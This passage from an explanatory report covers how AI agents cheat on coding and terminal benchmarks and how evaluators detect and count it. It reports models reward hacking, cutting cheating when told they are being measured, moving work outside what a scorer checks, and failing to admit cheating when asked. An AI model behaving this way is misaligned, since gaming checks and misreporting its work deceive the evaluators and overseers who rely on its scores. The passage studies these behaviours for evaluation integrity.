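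Results for models from late 2026 are mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in environments designed to tempt them into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the next lowest rate. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when a sentence in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly changed the older Fable 5.1's rate.

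Fable 5.2 also cheated on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with known flaws, after peralice had raised the target score. It moved much of the work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured. The study took only a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it gives some reason to doubt that a low rate of cheating in specially built tests applies to ordinary benchmarks. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a more favourable report, which concluded that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

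### Checking a published score

An exploitable benchmark doesn't show that a particular score is false, and neither does an unusual result. SWE-bench's maintainers once compared the patches in leaderboard submissions with the human fixes. About 7% of the patches in a typical SWE-bench Verified submission contained the human fix exactly, compared with 79% for an agent called Honeycomb.

Honeycomb's file contained 2,236 patches, although SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. Only 16 of the patches for those 500 tasks, about 3%, matched the human fix. The developers had probably uploaded the wrong file, with human fixes accidentally included among the extra patches. The harness had scored only the patches for the 500 tasks, so the mistake hadn't raised Honeycomb's score.

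This comparison would also miss the May exploit for SWE-bench Verified, because it ignores any file that the human fix didn't change, which would include the added settings file.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that 28.5% had tests weak enough to pass an incorrect patch. Across 134 submissions, pass rates were about 14 percentage points higher on tasks with weak tests than on other tasks of similar rated difficulty. Some of the extra passes are probably undeserved, but the gap doesn't establish that agents were cheating, because weak tests also accept honest but incomplete work.

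The records of a run are better evidence, though what they reveal depends on the method of cheating. Faked test results usually leave traces in the submitted files or the agent's commands. A copied fix can look like honest work in the final patch, so a reviewer has to see which pages and files the agent opened. Solutions hidden in the agent's program may leave no trace except a correct answer with no work leading up to it.

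Asking a model whether it cheated isn't enough, because AISI found that models didn't reliably admit it. NIST warns that spot checks can miss rare cases and recommends using language models to search all the records. Those language models also make mistakes, and Harbor's catalogue includes 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench runs for testing them, with separate labels for harness-level cheating and reward hacking on the task. Most of the runs show one or the other, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common either is.

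Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.
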